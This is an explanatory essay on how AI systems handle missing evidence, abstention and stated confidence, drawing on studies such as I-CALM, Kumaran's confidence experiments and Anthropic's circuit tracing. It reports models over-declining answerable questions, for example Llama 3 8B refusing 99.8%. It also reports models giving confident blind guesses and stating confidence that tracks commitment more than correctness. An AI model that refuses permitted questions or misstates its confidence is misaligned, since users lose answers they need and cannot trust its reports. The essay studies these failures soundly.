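o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy under ordinary grading therefore came from declining more often, not from having less knowledge.

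Developers have adopted part of the idea. By 2026, OpenAI's guidelines for its models ranked a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. Anthropic had reported a "net score", which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, so guessing is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests that state one are less like everyday use. Their scoring also doesn't account for hedged replies such as "I would guess...".

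### A blind answer can pass the threshold

In the missing chest X-ray example, a system that says "no pneumonia" without seeing a scan is right 90% of the time. With a threshold of 0.75, its expected gain is (0.9 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.6 points, so under this scoring it should answer.

A higher threshold discourages only some blind answers. At 0.9 the blind answer breaks even, and at 0.95 it loses a point on average. But if a user asks about a finding that appears in one scan in a thousand, a blind "no" is right 99.9% of the time and gains 0.9 points on average even at a threshold of 0.99. Having the system answer twice wouldn't help either, because it would say "no" both times.

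A threshold can even make a system decline the wrong questions. If the system in the table answered only when it was at least 85% sure, it would decline 200 scans it had examined and still answer "no pneumonia" for every scan that never arrived.

A system may decline to answer because its answer is likely to be wrong, or because nothing in the input distinguishes this case from others of its kind. Both reasons apply to a birthday that the model never learned, since a blind guess is nearly always wrong. Only the second applies when one answer is so common that guessing it would usually be right.

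| | Best answer is probably right | Best answer is probably wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Input supports the question** | A clear scan of healthy lungs | A blurred scan that could show any of several diseases |
| **Input doesn't support it** | A missing scan, with a question about a rare finding | A missing scan, with a question about which of ten diseases it shows |

A confidence threshold separates the columns of this table but not the rows. To separate the rows, the system has to check whether the scan arrived and whether it shows the relevant part of the body. A developer can change the scan to test whether the system's answer depends on it. If the system says "no pneumonia" whatever the scan shows, its answer doesn't depend on the scan, even if it is often right.

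El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a rule that doesn't use a confidence threshold. It assumes that one classifier in a list of candidates is always right. The system discards every classifier that gets a training example wrong, and answers a new question only if all the remaining ones agree. Under that assumption it never makes a mistake, and they prove that no other error-free rule can answer more questions. If the rule were extended to missing scans, the system would decline to answer whatever the base rate, because "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" both fit everything it has received.

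Requiring unanimity is too strict for most real uses, though. If the list is finite, the system declines fewer questions as it sees more examples. But El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with an infinite list, even one of simple linear classifiers, it may have to decline every question.

### Rewarding "I don't know" in the prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt alone can make a model decline questions it would probably get wrong. They used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Their prompt asked the model for its confidence from 0 to 1, announced a score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The researchers didn't use these scores to train the model. Whenever the model declined, they asked for its best guess anyway,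 to find out whether declining had prevented a mistake.

GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions when given no further instructions, and 53.3% of its answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56.4%, and 35.5% of its answers were wrong. Zong and colleagues also tested a prompt that only told it to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Their percentages convert to these counts per 1,000 questions:

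| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 453 | 517 | 30 |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 226 | 64 | 710 |
| Confidence, points and principles | 364 | 200 | 436 |

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that rewarding refusals can't solve the problem, because a language model can't detect when it lacks support for an answer. If that were true, GPT-5 mini should have withheld right and wrong answers about equally often. With the full prompt, it withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and only 19% of those that would have been right. The model evidently has some information about which of its answers are reliable, but far from enough to catch every mistake.

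Each part of the prompt helped. Without the points, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong. Without the principles, it answered 68%, and 42% were wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25%, so stating its confidence seems to have kept it from declining too often. The reward for declining affected its behaviour far more than the reward for a right answer or the penalty for a wrong one.

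GPT-5 mini still didn't follow the announced points very well. If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering beats declining when p − (1 − p) is more than 0.4, so p must be more than 0.7. If the model had estimated its chances correctly, over 70% of its answers would have been right, but only 64.5% were. Zong and colleagues also tried a simpler method, ranking the model's answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number from the top. This did slightly better, with 32.3% of answers wrong compared with 35.5% for the full prompt. The full prompt did better than the simpler method with the other two models in the comparison, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B.

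Every question in PopQA has a known answer, so the experiment shows how well models withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, not whether they would detect that a scan is missing. AbstentionBench does include questions that nobody could answer from the information given.

### The cost of declining too often

Simply telling GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain produced 136 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions than the full prompt, but also 138 fewer right ones. Which is better depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. Zong and colleagues consider the simple instruction impractical because it makes models decline so much. Yet under the point system in their own prompt, the simple instruction would score 0.45 per question, compared with 0.34 for the full prompt and 0.40 for declining everything. If users need answers, 0.4 points for every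 refusal is evidently too many.

The same simple instruction made Llama 3 8B decline 99.8% of the questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a small test on older models, found a milder form of the problem. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to abstain when they lacked evidence stopped them from answering questions they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

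Heavy penalties can make a model too cautious if the grading is unreliable. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an automatic grader can mark a valid answer wrong because it is missing from the list of accepted answers. With a penalty of 9, one such error cancels out nine right answers, and a model trained on those scores could learn to decline questions it can answer.

The harm from a refusal also depends on what the user can do next. Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person who needs to know how long they have to file a claim. A friend who has just filed one in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the person can't afford a lawyer. Saying "I don't know" would be safer for the friend, but the injured person might then miss the deadline.

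When a scan is missing, declining inconveniences the user only slightly, because they can send it again. With a penalty of 3, the system in the table earns an average of 0.77 points on scans it can see, compared with 0.6 for answering "no pneumonia" without seeing the scan. Asking for the scan is therefore better if more than about 78% of users resend it, even if the system earns nothing from the rest. If nobody ever recorded the answer, asking again can't help, and a base rate may be more useful to the user than a refusal.

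## What a number or an "I don't know" tells the listener

A base rate helps users only if they know they are getting one, so what a system should say can differ from the credence it should act on. Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to sort requests by urgency, and one arrives without its X-ray. The system needs an estimate of the chance of pneumonia to place the request in the queue, and if its best estimate is 10%, it should use that. But the doctor waiting for a reply mainly needs to know that the X-ray is missing.

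### Apples on a tree nobody has seen

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, drew this distinction in an edited chat transcript from 2006. Readers later discussed it in a forum thread, *SEQ RERUN “I don’t know”*. In the chat, a friend asks how many apples are on a tree outside that neither of them has seen, and Yudkowsky says 10 to 1,000. The friend would rather say "I don't know", because listeners may mistake the range for knowledge and get angry if it's wrong.

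Yudkowsky replies that people have to act on some estimate, whatever they say. Someone who claims to have no idea whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work still either signs up or doesn't. He would also bet a dollar to win a million that the tree has fewer than 20 apples, so he must think that fairly likely.

Accepting that bet shows only that his probability is above about one in a million, so the argument proves less than it seems to. Everyday decisions often reveal just as little. If you take an umbrella whenever you think the chance of rain is above 20%, leaving it at home shows that you put the chance at 20% or less, but not whether you put it at 2% or 15%. Having to act forces you to choose as if the chance were above or below some threshold, which someone whose credence is a range can also do.

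Next, the friend asks for the name of a man outside. Yudkowsky doesn't know it, but he knows that Michael is a common name and that a random string of letters is an unlikely one. An alien who had to guess the man's name would find this useful, so telling the alien "I don't know" would be unhelpful. Yudkowsky has no such knowledge about the alien's own name, so for that question he uses an "ignorance prior", a starting distribution that spreads his credence evenly over every possible name. A name he has just made up gets no extra credence for sounding alien.

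Even here, the spread depends on how he lists the possibilities. Nobody can spread credence evenly over infinitely many names, so he has to set a maximum length. With a 26-letter alphabet and any long maximum, about 96% of the allowed names have exactly the maximum length, so he would be nearly certain that the alien's name is as long as he allows.

Yudkowsky accepts "I don't know" as a reply when the listener already has the same ignorance prior as he does, because he then has nothing to add. This is rarely true between a person and an AI system. For example, the system may know how common pneumonia is when the user doesn't, and the user may not have mentioned that the patient has a fever. If the system says only "I don't know", the user doesn't learn the base rate and may not realise that the fever is worth mentioning.

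He is less sympathetic to the friend's other reason, that an employee who says "I don't know" can't get into trouble for being wrong. The boss still has to act, and will now do so without whatever the employee knew. Developers have a similar motive when a wrong answer from their model would embarrass them more than a refusal.

### What listeners hear

One reader in the later thread defends "I don't know" as meaning "I probably know no more about this than you do". If the speaker knows no more than the listener, then adjusting for "10 to 1,000" only adds noise to the listener's own estimate. Another reader replies that the range reflects what Yudkowsky knows about apple trees, so someone who knows less about them can learn from it.

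They could also be misled. The range leaves out zero, and as a third reader points out, the tree could easily have no apples. Yudkowsky had assumed that it was an apple tree in bloom, which nobody could have guessed from the range. (A tree in bloom has no apples on it yet.)

The best reply also depends on what the listener wants to do, even when the speaker's confidence stays the same. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagines being 95% sure that a box weighs between 10 and 50 pounds. If someone asks what it weighs, "I don't know" is reasonable, because the range is too wide for most purposes. If they explain that the courier's limit is 70 pounds, it is more useful to say that the box is very probably under the limit. If a mistake would get them killed, it is more useful to tell them where to find scales.

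Some listeners take any number as a sign of expertise. A reader in *SEQ RERUN “I don’t know”* suspects that many people who hear "55%" will react as if they had heard "75%", and concludes that "I don't know" may serve them better. If the reader is right about how people react, the Brier score supports that conclusion. When the correct credence is 55%, acting on 75% adds 0.04 to the average penalty, while acting on 50% adds only 0.0025.

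Another reader would keep the number but put a warning in front of it, such as "I'm making this up, but". The same reader suggests that people who understand probability could report their evidence instead of their conclusion. Suppose you start at even odds and have three independent clues, each favouring a claim by 5 to 1. Your odds should now be 125 to 1, or about 99%. A listener who already has one of the clues can add the other two and reach the same odds. If you tell them only "99%", they may treat it as entirely new evidence and end up at 625 to 1.

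An AI system can cause this kind of double counting. If a doctor has already taken into account that 10% of scans show pneumonia, and the system reports that 10% as though it came from the patient's own X-ray, the doctor may count the same fact twice.

### Can the listener always ask?

Scott Alexander denies that a probability should tell the listener how much the speaker knows. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* asks for the probability of heads in three cases:

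- a fair coin;
- a coin that you think is biased, though you don't know towards which side;
- some unknown process, perhaps a roulette wheel or an election, whose outcomes someone has sorted into two groups and labelled "heads" and "tails" without telling you which is which.

The answer is 50% each time, although you know a great deal about the first case and almost nothing about the third. Alexander concludes that 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, not how much information is behind it.

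In the third case, 50% is justified only because the labels are hidden. Suppose the process is an election that one party has an 80% chance of winning. If that party is equally likely to be labelled "heads" or "tails", the probability of heads is half of 80% plus half of 20%, which is 50%. A user who asks whether a scan shows pneumonia hasn't hidden any labels, so this reasoning gives the system no grounds for saying 50%.

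Alexander's broader point survives, because ordinary answers don't show how much thought or evidence is behind them either. "No" is a fine answer to whether vaccines cause autism, which many good studies have examined, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied. A philosopher who has spent a lifetime on the existence of God and a teenager who has spent two seconds on it can both say "I'm not sure". A listener who wants to know what is behind the answer can ask.

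This rule is reasonable in a conversation between friends. It works less well for an AI system, because a user who mistakes a base rate for a reading of their scan won't know to ask. Another program may also pass the number on to a doctor who never sees the conversation and has nobody to ask.

People seldom ask a chatbot how confident it is, even when they can. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month. For health and medical advice, 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the two least common of the seven ways to check an answer that the survey listed. People were much more likely to search online or look at the chatbot's sources.

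### Saying how far the number could move

A speaker can show how sure they are of a probability by giving one price at which they would buy a bet and another at which they would sell it. Before the 2008 US election, one of Yudkowsky's readers was willing to pay 23 for a ticket that would be worth 100 if Hillary Clinton won, or to sell one for 29. For a ticket on someone recovering from cryonic suspension by 2040, the reader's prices were 8 and 44. The wider gap shows that the reader was less sure of the right odds for cryonics.

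Another reader objected that anyone with a credence of 25% should buy at any price below 25 and sell at any price above it. But trading costs money and most people dislike risk, so a wide gap between someone's buying and selling prices can reflect caution about the bet as well as doubt about the number.

The doctor Gregory Lewis has a more direct proposal, which is to give a precise number and say how far more work would probably move it. For example, you might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, and add that another five hours of research would probably move your estimate by 6 percentage points. Or you could give the range in which you think a panel of excellent forecasters would end up, such as 0 to 45%.

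Lewis wants this to replace the habit of rounding uncertain numbers. Changing 12% to "roughly 10%" introduces an error of a sixth into every later calculation and doesn't tell the listener how uncertain you are, even though it sounds more modest. He cites research in which rounding forecasts to seven levels measurably worsened even mediocre forecasters' scores, though only by a percent or so. Critics worry that a stranger who hears "12.4%" will assume the speaker is an expert. Lewis replies that people will fix on whatever number they hear, so it might as well be the best one.

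His proposal suits the missing X-ray well. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the careful reader gave a 40% chance of pneumonia to the 200 suspicious scans and 2.5% to the other 800. Before the scan arrives, the same system could say, "10% for scans like this. Once I see yours, I'll probably say either about 40% or about 2.5%." These figures are consistent because a fifth of 40% plus four-fifths of 2.5% is 10%. If they averaged 20%, the system should already say 20%. On average, seeing the scan would move its estimate by 12 percentage points, which gives the user a good reason to send it again.

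For a fair coin, the system could say that nothing the user is likely to tell it would move its estimate from 50%. This distinguishes the coin from the scan, but an estimate can be stable without being well-founded. An estimate of how many people in Rome were asleep when Caesar died is unlikely to change, because nobody counted them, but very little evidence supports it. So the system has to say which evidence it means and whether anyone could get it. If the system can't tell what a question means, as with a made-up word, it can't say what evidence would be relevant.

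Some people who give a range such as 30–50% have a single credence now, and the range is their forecast of where it would end up if they thought for longer. Others give a range because their probability is imprecise, meaning they have no single credence. A listener who hears only "30–50%" can't tell which the speaker means.

### How people understand an AI's confidence

Single numbers are also ambiguous. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot that displayed its confidence in medical answers. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

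When a system has received no evidence, its confidence figure can mislead the user even if it is correct as a probability. For example, if a patient's scan never arrived and the system says it is "90% confident" that the patient doesn't have pneumonia, the user may believe it has checked the scan.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot, which gave a correct or incorrect answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. One group saw no extra information, and another saw icons for the chatbot's sources. The rest saw high or low confidence shown as a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence alongside the sources.

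The signals had little effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The low-confidence answers still scored above the middle of the scale, even though some people saw them marked "30%". Ratings usually did not differ from those of people who saw no signal. Most interviewees had said they preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment people trusted the chatbot least when it gave a percentage, again by a small margin.

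Participants' trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when they learned that the answer was right and fell by an average of 1.42 points when they learned that it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more after high-confidence signals (0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots may do better to err on the side of low confidence.

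That might protect the chatbot's reputation, but it has the same weakness as the employee's "I don't know". If a system is right 85% of the time and says 60%, users will spend time checking answers they could have relied on, or ignore good advice. It seems better for chatbots to explain what a confidence figure means and what it is based on, such as agreement among sources, as the researchers also suggest.

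The experiment may understate the effect of confidence signals. Each participant saw only one screenshot of someone else's conversation, so they couldn't learn whether the signals were reliable, and they didn't have to act on the answer. The experiment also tested only confidence in answers the chatbot had given, so no one saw a chatbot say that it had received nothing to base an answer on.

### When an AI always has an answer

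An AI system's answers can also affect whether its users admit they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

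Participants could decline any question. The researchers counted blanks and random typing as declining, and counted a hesitant guess like "green?" as an answer. In the first four experiments, people in the AI groups chose whether to see the model's advice. In the last experiment, it appeared automatically. Some groups in the last three experiments also won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

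| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

People with access to the AI rarely declined to answer, and their answers were worse. In the groups with no money at stake in experiments 2 to 4, people got about 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it, so those with AI must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right. They were also much more confident. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, and with no money at stake it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

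The risk of losing money made people slightly more careful. In experiment 2, they asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions when they could lose money, compared with 5.44 when they couldn't, and the share of right answers in the AI group rose from 10% to 17%. The AI group in that experiment still lost an average of about 6 cents per question, against about 1 cent for the group without AI. Both groups would have done better by declining every question. The researchers had predicted that money would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it.

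Experiment 2 was also where people without AI declined to answer least often. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people to rate their confidence after every question encouraged them to guess. In the experiment by Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini also declined far less often when the prompt asked for its confidence.

Since the advice was nearly always wrong, these results don't show how people treat an AI that is usually right, and relying on such an AI might be sensible. The stakes were small, all the questions were about films, and the researchers didn't record whether people looked for answers elsewhere. Most importantly for a system without evidence, the advice in four of the five experiments came from a fixed set of wrong answers. The experiments can't show whether an AI that said "I don't know" would have made people readier to say it too or sent them back to their own guesses.

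Blind guesses may do harm that scoring rules miss. The Brier score measures only how far the reported probability is from the outcome, but a confident answer may also stop a user who would otherwise have said "I don't know" and looked for better evidence.

### What developers ask of their models

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. It also tells a model to say explicitly when it can't carry out an instruction. This rule seems to cover a model asked to read a scan that never arrived.

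According to the same document, when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the system cuts part of it, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. An X-ray that arrived an hour ago might therefore no longer be available. In that case, the model could truthfully say "I can't see an image" but not "No image came through."

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

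Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is a constitution. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. A rule such as "say so if you can't do it" is easy to test with a missing scan. A general commitment to honesty may be more useful when no rule covers the situation, such as when a number is correct but the user is likely to misunderstand it.

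Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. When the scan is missing, the model can easily say there is no image, but it is harder to decide whether to add a base rate that some users will mistake for a diagnosis.

The new Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model undermines someone's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. It recommends that the model raise relevant considerations and help the user think them through. By that standard, a system shouldn't withhold the base rate from a user who asks for it merely because some people would misread it.

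## What language models report about their own confidence

A developer who wants a system to admit ignorance or give a base rate needs a way to find out how sure the model is. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, so the developer can end a prompt with "Does the scan show pneumonia? Answer:" and read off the probability of "yes". Another method is to ask the question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and count how often the answers agree. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, and its reply is called verbalized confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), for example, prompts models for a letter from A to D and then either a percentage or a hedge in words, such as "Possibly c".

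### What each method can detect

Suppose the scan is missing and the model uses the base rate of 10%. It gives "no" a probability of 90%, which it might also give after reading a fairly clear scan. If the developer asks three times, all three answers will be "no" about 73% of the time (0.9³). Neither the probability nor the repeated answers show that the scan is missing.

Checking whether repeated answers agree is more useful for a birthday the model never learned. A model that guesses evenly among 365 dates would give the same date all three times only about once in 133,000 attempts. Repeated sampling can reveal that a model doesn't know the answer when it has many possible guesses and doesn't favour any of them.

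Verbalized confidence can include a reason, such as "no image arrived", which the other methods can't. But the number a model writes may not match the probabilities it computes. Like any single probability, that number also doesn't show whether it comes from knowledge or ignorance.

### Early findings

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the options were labelled with letters. Without a list of options, a model would split probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although they are the same answer. Calibration got significantly worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

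For open questions, researchers had a model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and they used the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The predicted chance of success rose when the prompt included a relevant document, so it depended on evidence as well as on the topic. The predictions were poorly calibrated on kinds of tasks that this training did not include.

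The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes later work on stated confidence. Lin and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to write a percentage such as "61%" with its answers. Tian and colleagues (2023) simply asked models for percentages or phrases like "highly likely". For chatbots trained on human feedback, these statements could be better calibrated than the models' word probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that models such as GPT-4 were overconfident and that no single way of asking worked well across models and subjects.

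According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small chatbots (3 to 9 billion parameters) still state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On 100 trivia questions, stated confidence scored 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for another, while agreement with three further samples scored only 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors. In six of those 17 errors, every sample gave the same wrong answer, because a model with a firm misconception repeats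 it. Asking about the same answers in equivalent words changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average.

### What a model predicts from "N/A"

Developers can also measure which answer a model favours before it sees any evidence, without asking it about its confidence. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 two labelled film reviews, "Subpar acting" (negative) and "Beautiful film" (positive), followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

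The model's prediction for an input with no content measures the prior it actually uses. In Bayesian terms, the odds that a review is positive after seeing it are the odds before seeing it multiplied by a factor for the evidence. With no content, that factor is 1, so the prediction gives the prior odds. These may differ from the model's answer to a direct question about how common positive reviews are.

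Zhao and colleagues traced the preferences to three causes:

- GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples in the prompt.
- It favoured labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and then one negative, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- It favoured words that were common in its training data. When sorting texts into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

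None of these is a reason to expect a good review. The "N/A" result is therefore a prior in that it determines the model's predictions, but it isn't a considered estimate of a base rate.

To correct it, the researchers divided each label's probability by the probability it received for empty inputs, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. If GPT-3 gives a review a 60% chance of being positive, the correction lowers that to 48%, because GPT-3 gives "positive" more than 60% even when there is no review. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

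It also assumes that the right answer to an empty input is an even split. That was reasonable for a test with equal numbers of good and bad reviews. But if a model gives pneumonia a 10% probability when it has no scan, that may be the correct base rate, and the same correction would raise it to 50%.

An input that looks empty may also carry information. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task where the model must say whether one sentence follows from another. If both sentences are "N/A", the model leans towards saying that one follows from the other, presumably because they are identical.

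### Do models act on their confidence?

A model might compute a sensible confidence but not use it when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for a connection between confidence and the decision to answer in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They used 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, rewritten with four options each.

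In the first phase, the models had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, which they calibrated using separate questions. They also showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

The second phase added a fifth option, for declining. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, though they all had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. With the extra option, it gave about 34 fewer right answers and about 23 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

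GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase was the best predictor of which questions it would decline in the second. That confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was about 77%, and each extra 10 points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline.

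In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma 3's confidence directly to test whether it causes the model's choice to answer or decline. They compared the model's internal activity on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, and took the difference as a pattern that represents confidence. They then added or subtracted this pattern while the model responded to 500 other questions, a technique called activation steering. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from a shift of probability between the four answers and the option of declining. Most of the rest came from a change in how readily Gemma declined at a given level of confidence.

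The way the questions were chosen weakens this evidence. The researchers picked the 50 questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining, so the pattern may partly represent the option of declining. In that case, adding the pattern would change how often Gemma declines even if confidence played no part.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to decline to answer if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o responded about as strongly to the threshold as to its own confidence, but it didn't apply the rule accurately. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma hardly ever declined with the same prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the most effective one.

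For all four models, stated confidence also helped predict which questions the model declined, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities of the answers. However, stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

That last result suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects something besides its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) investigated this with eight models. Four answered immediately (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B), and four reasoned at length first (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode). The questions came from four tests, ranging from SimpleQA to the very difficult HLE.

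Each model answered a question and stated its confidence without being told about the next step. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran calculated

gap = AUROC for predicting the choice to commit − AUROC for predicting a right answer.

Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and confidence scale, the average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence and close to zero for the probability of the chosen answer. In the models that answered immediately, that probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

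Stated confidence could predict whether a model commits to an answer better than it predicts correctness, even if it were only a rough estimate of the truth. Suppose a model always withholds an answer when its stated confidence is below 60%. Its stated confidence then predicts its choice perfectly, but predicts correctness only as well as the estimate allows. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's probability could account for. If stated confidence were just a noisier estimate of the truth, the remainder should have predicted nothing. For confidence on the ten-step scale, the remainder still predicted the choice to commit (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

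The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activity just after it had answered, before any mention of withholding the answer. The classifiers predicted whether it would later commit to the answer rather than withhold it (AUROC 0.94) much better than they predicted whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.66). Steering Gemma 4 with an activity pattern specific to stated confidence also changed how often it withheld answers. Because that pattern came from a stage with no option to withhold, this experiment largely avoids the weakness in the earlier steering test.

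A user who reads "90% confident" should therefore take it mainly as a sign that the model will keep its answer, and as weaker evidence that the answer is right. The strength of that evidence depends on the model and the subject, as the much higher scores in the small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues suggest. Developers can measure it by comparing a model's stated confidence with its record on similar questions. For models that reason at length, the stated number may still be the best one available. In four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make, it separated right from wrong answers better than the answer's probability did, perhaps because much of a reasoning model's uncertainty has disappeared by the time it writes the final answer.

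All the questions had right answers, as in the PopQA experiment, so neither study shows whether a model would detect that a scan was missing.

### How one Claude model recognises that it can't answer

Researchers have partly traced what happens inside a model when it declines a question about someone it has never heard of. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the process in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

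1. When a user asks a question, a group of internal features representing "can't answer" is active by default. Left alone, it leads the model to say that it doesn't have enough information.
2. If the question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers become active and suppress the "can't answer" group. The model then answers.
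3. If the name is unfamiliar, such as "Michael Batkin", nothing suppresses the default, and the model declines.

The researchers tested this account by switching on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin. The model then said quite consistently that he played chess.

The same thing can happen without any interference. The model may recognise a name but have little other information about the person. If the name still suppresses the default, the model gives a plausible answer. For example, when asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one he didn't write, but when asked about a less famous researcher, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one.

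Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, also found internal signals that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. Neither result is a complete explanation. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

The default seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested older models without that training and found that they used no more hedging words for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones. For example, GPT-2 XL completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people" and a population density.

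A check based on familiarity could easily fail when a scan is missing, because the model can recognise the topic without having received the evidence. "Pneumonia" and "chest X-ray" are familiar terms, and the model may know a lot about both. Anthropic's account covers questions about named people, so applying it to questions about images is a guess.

### Invented names and unknowable questions

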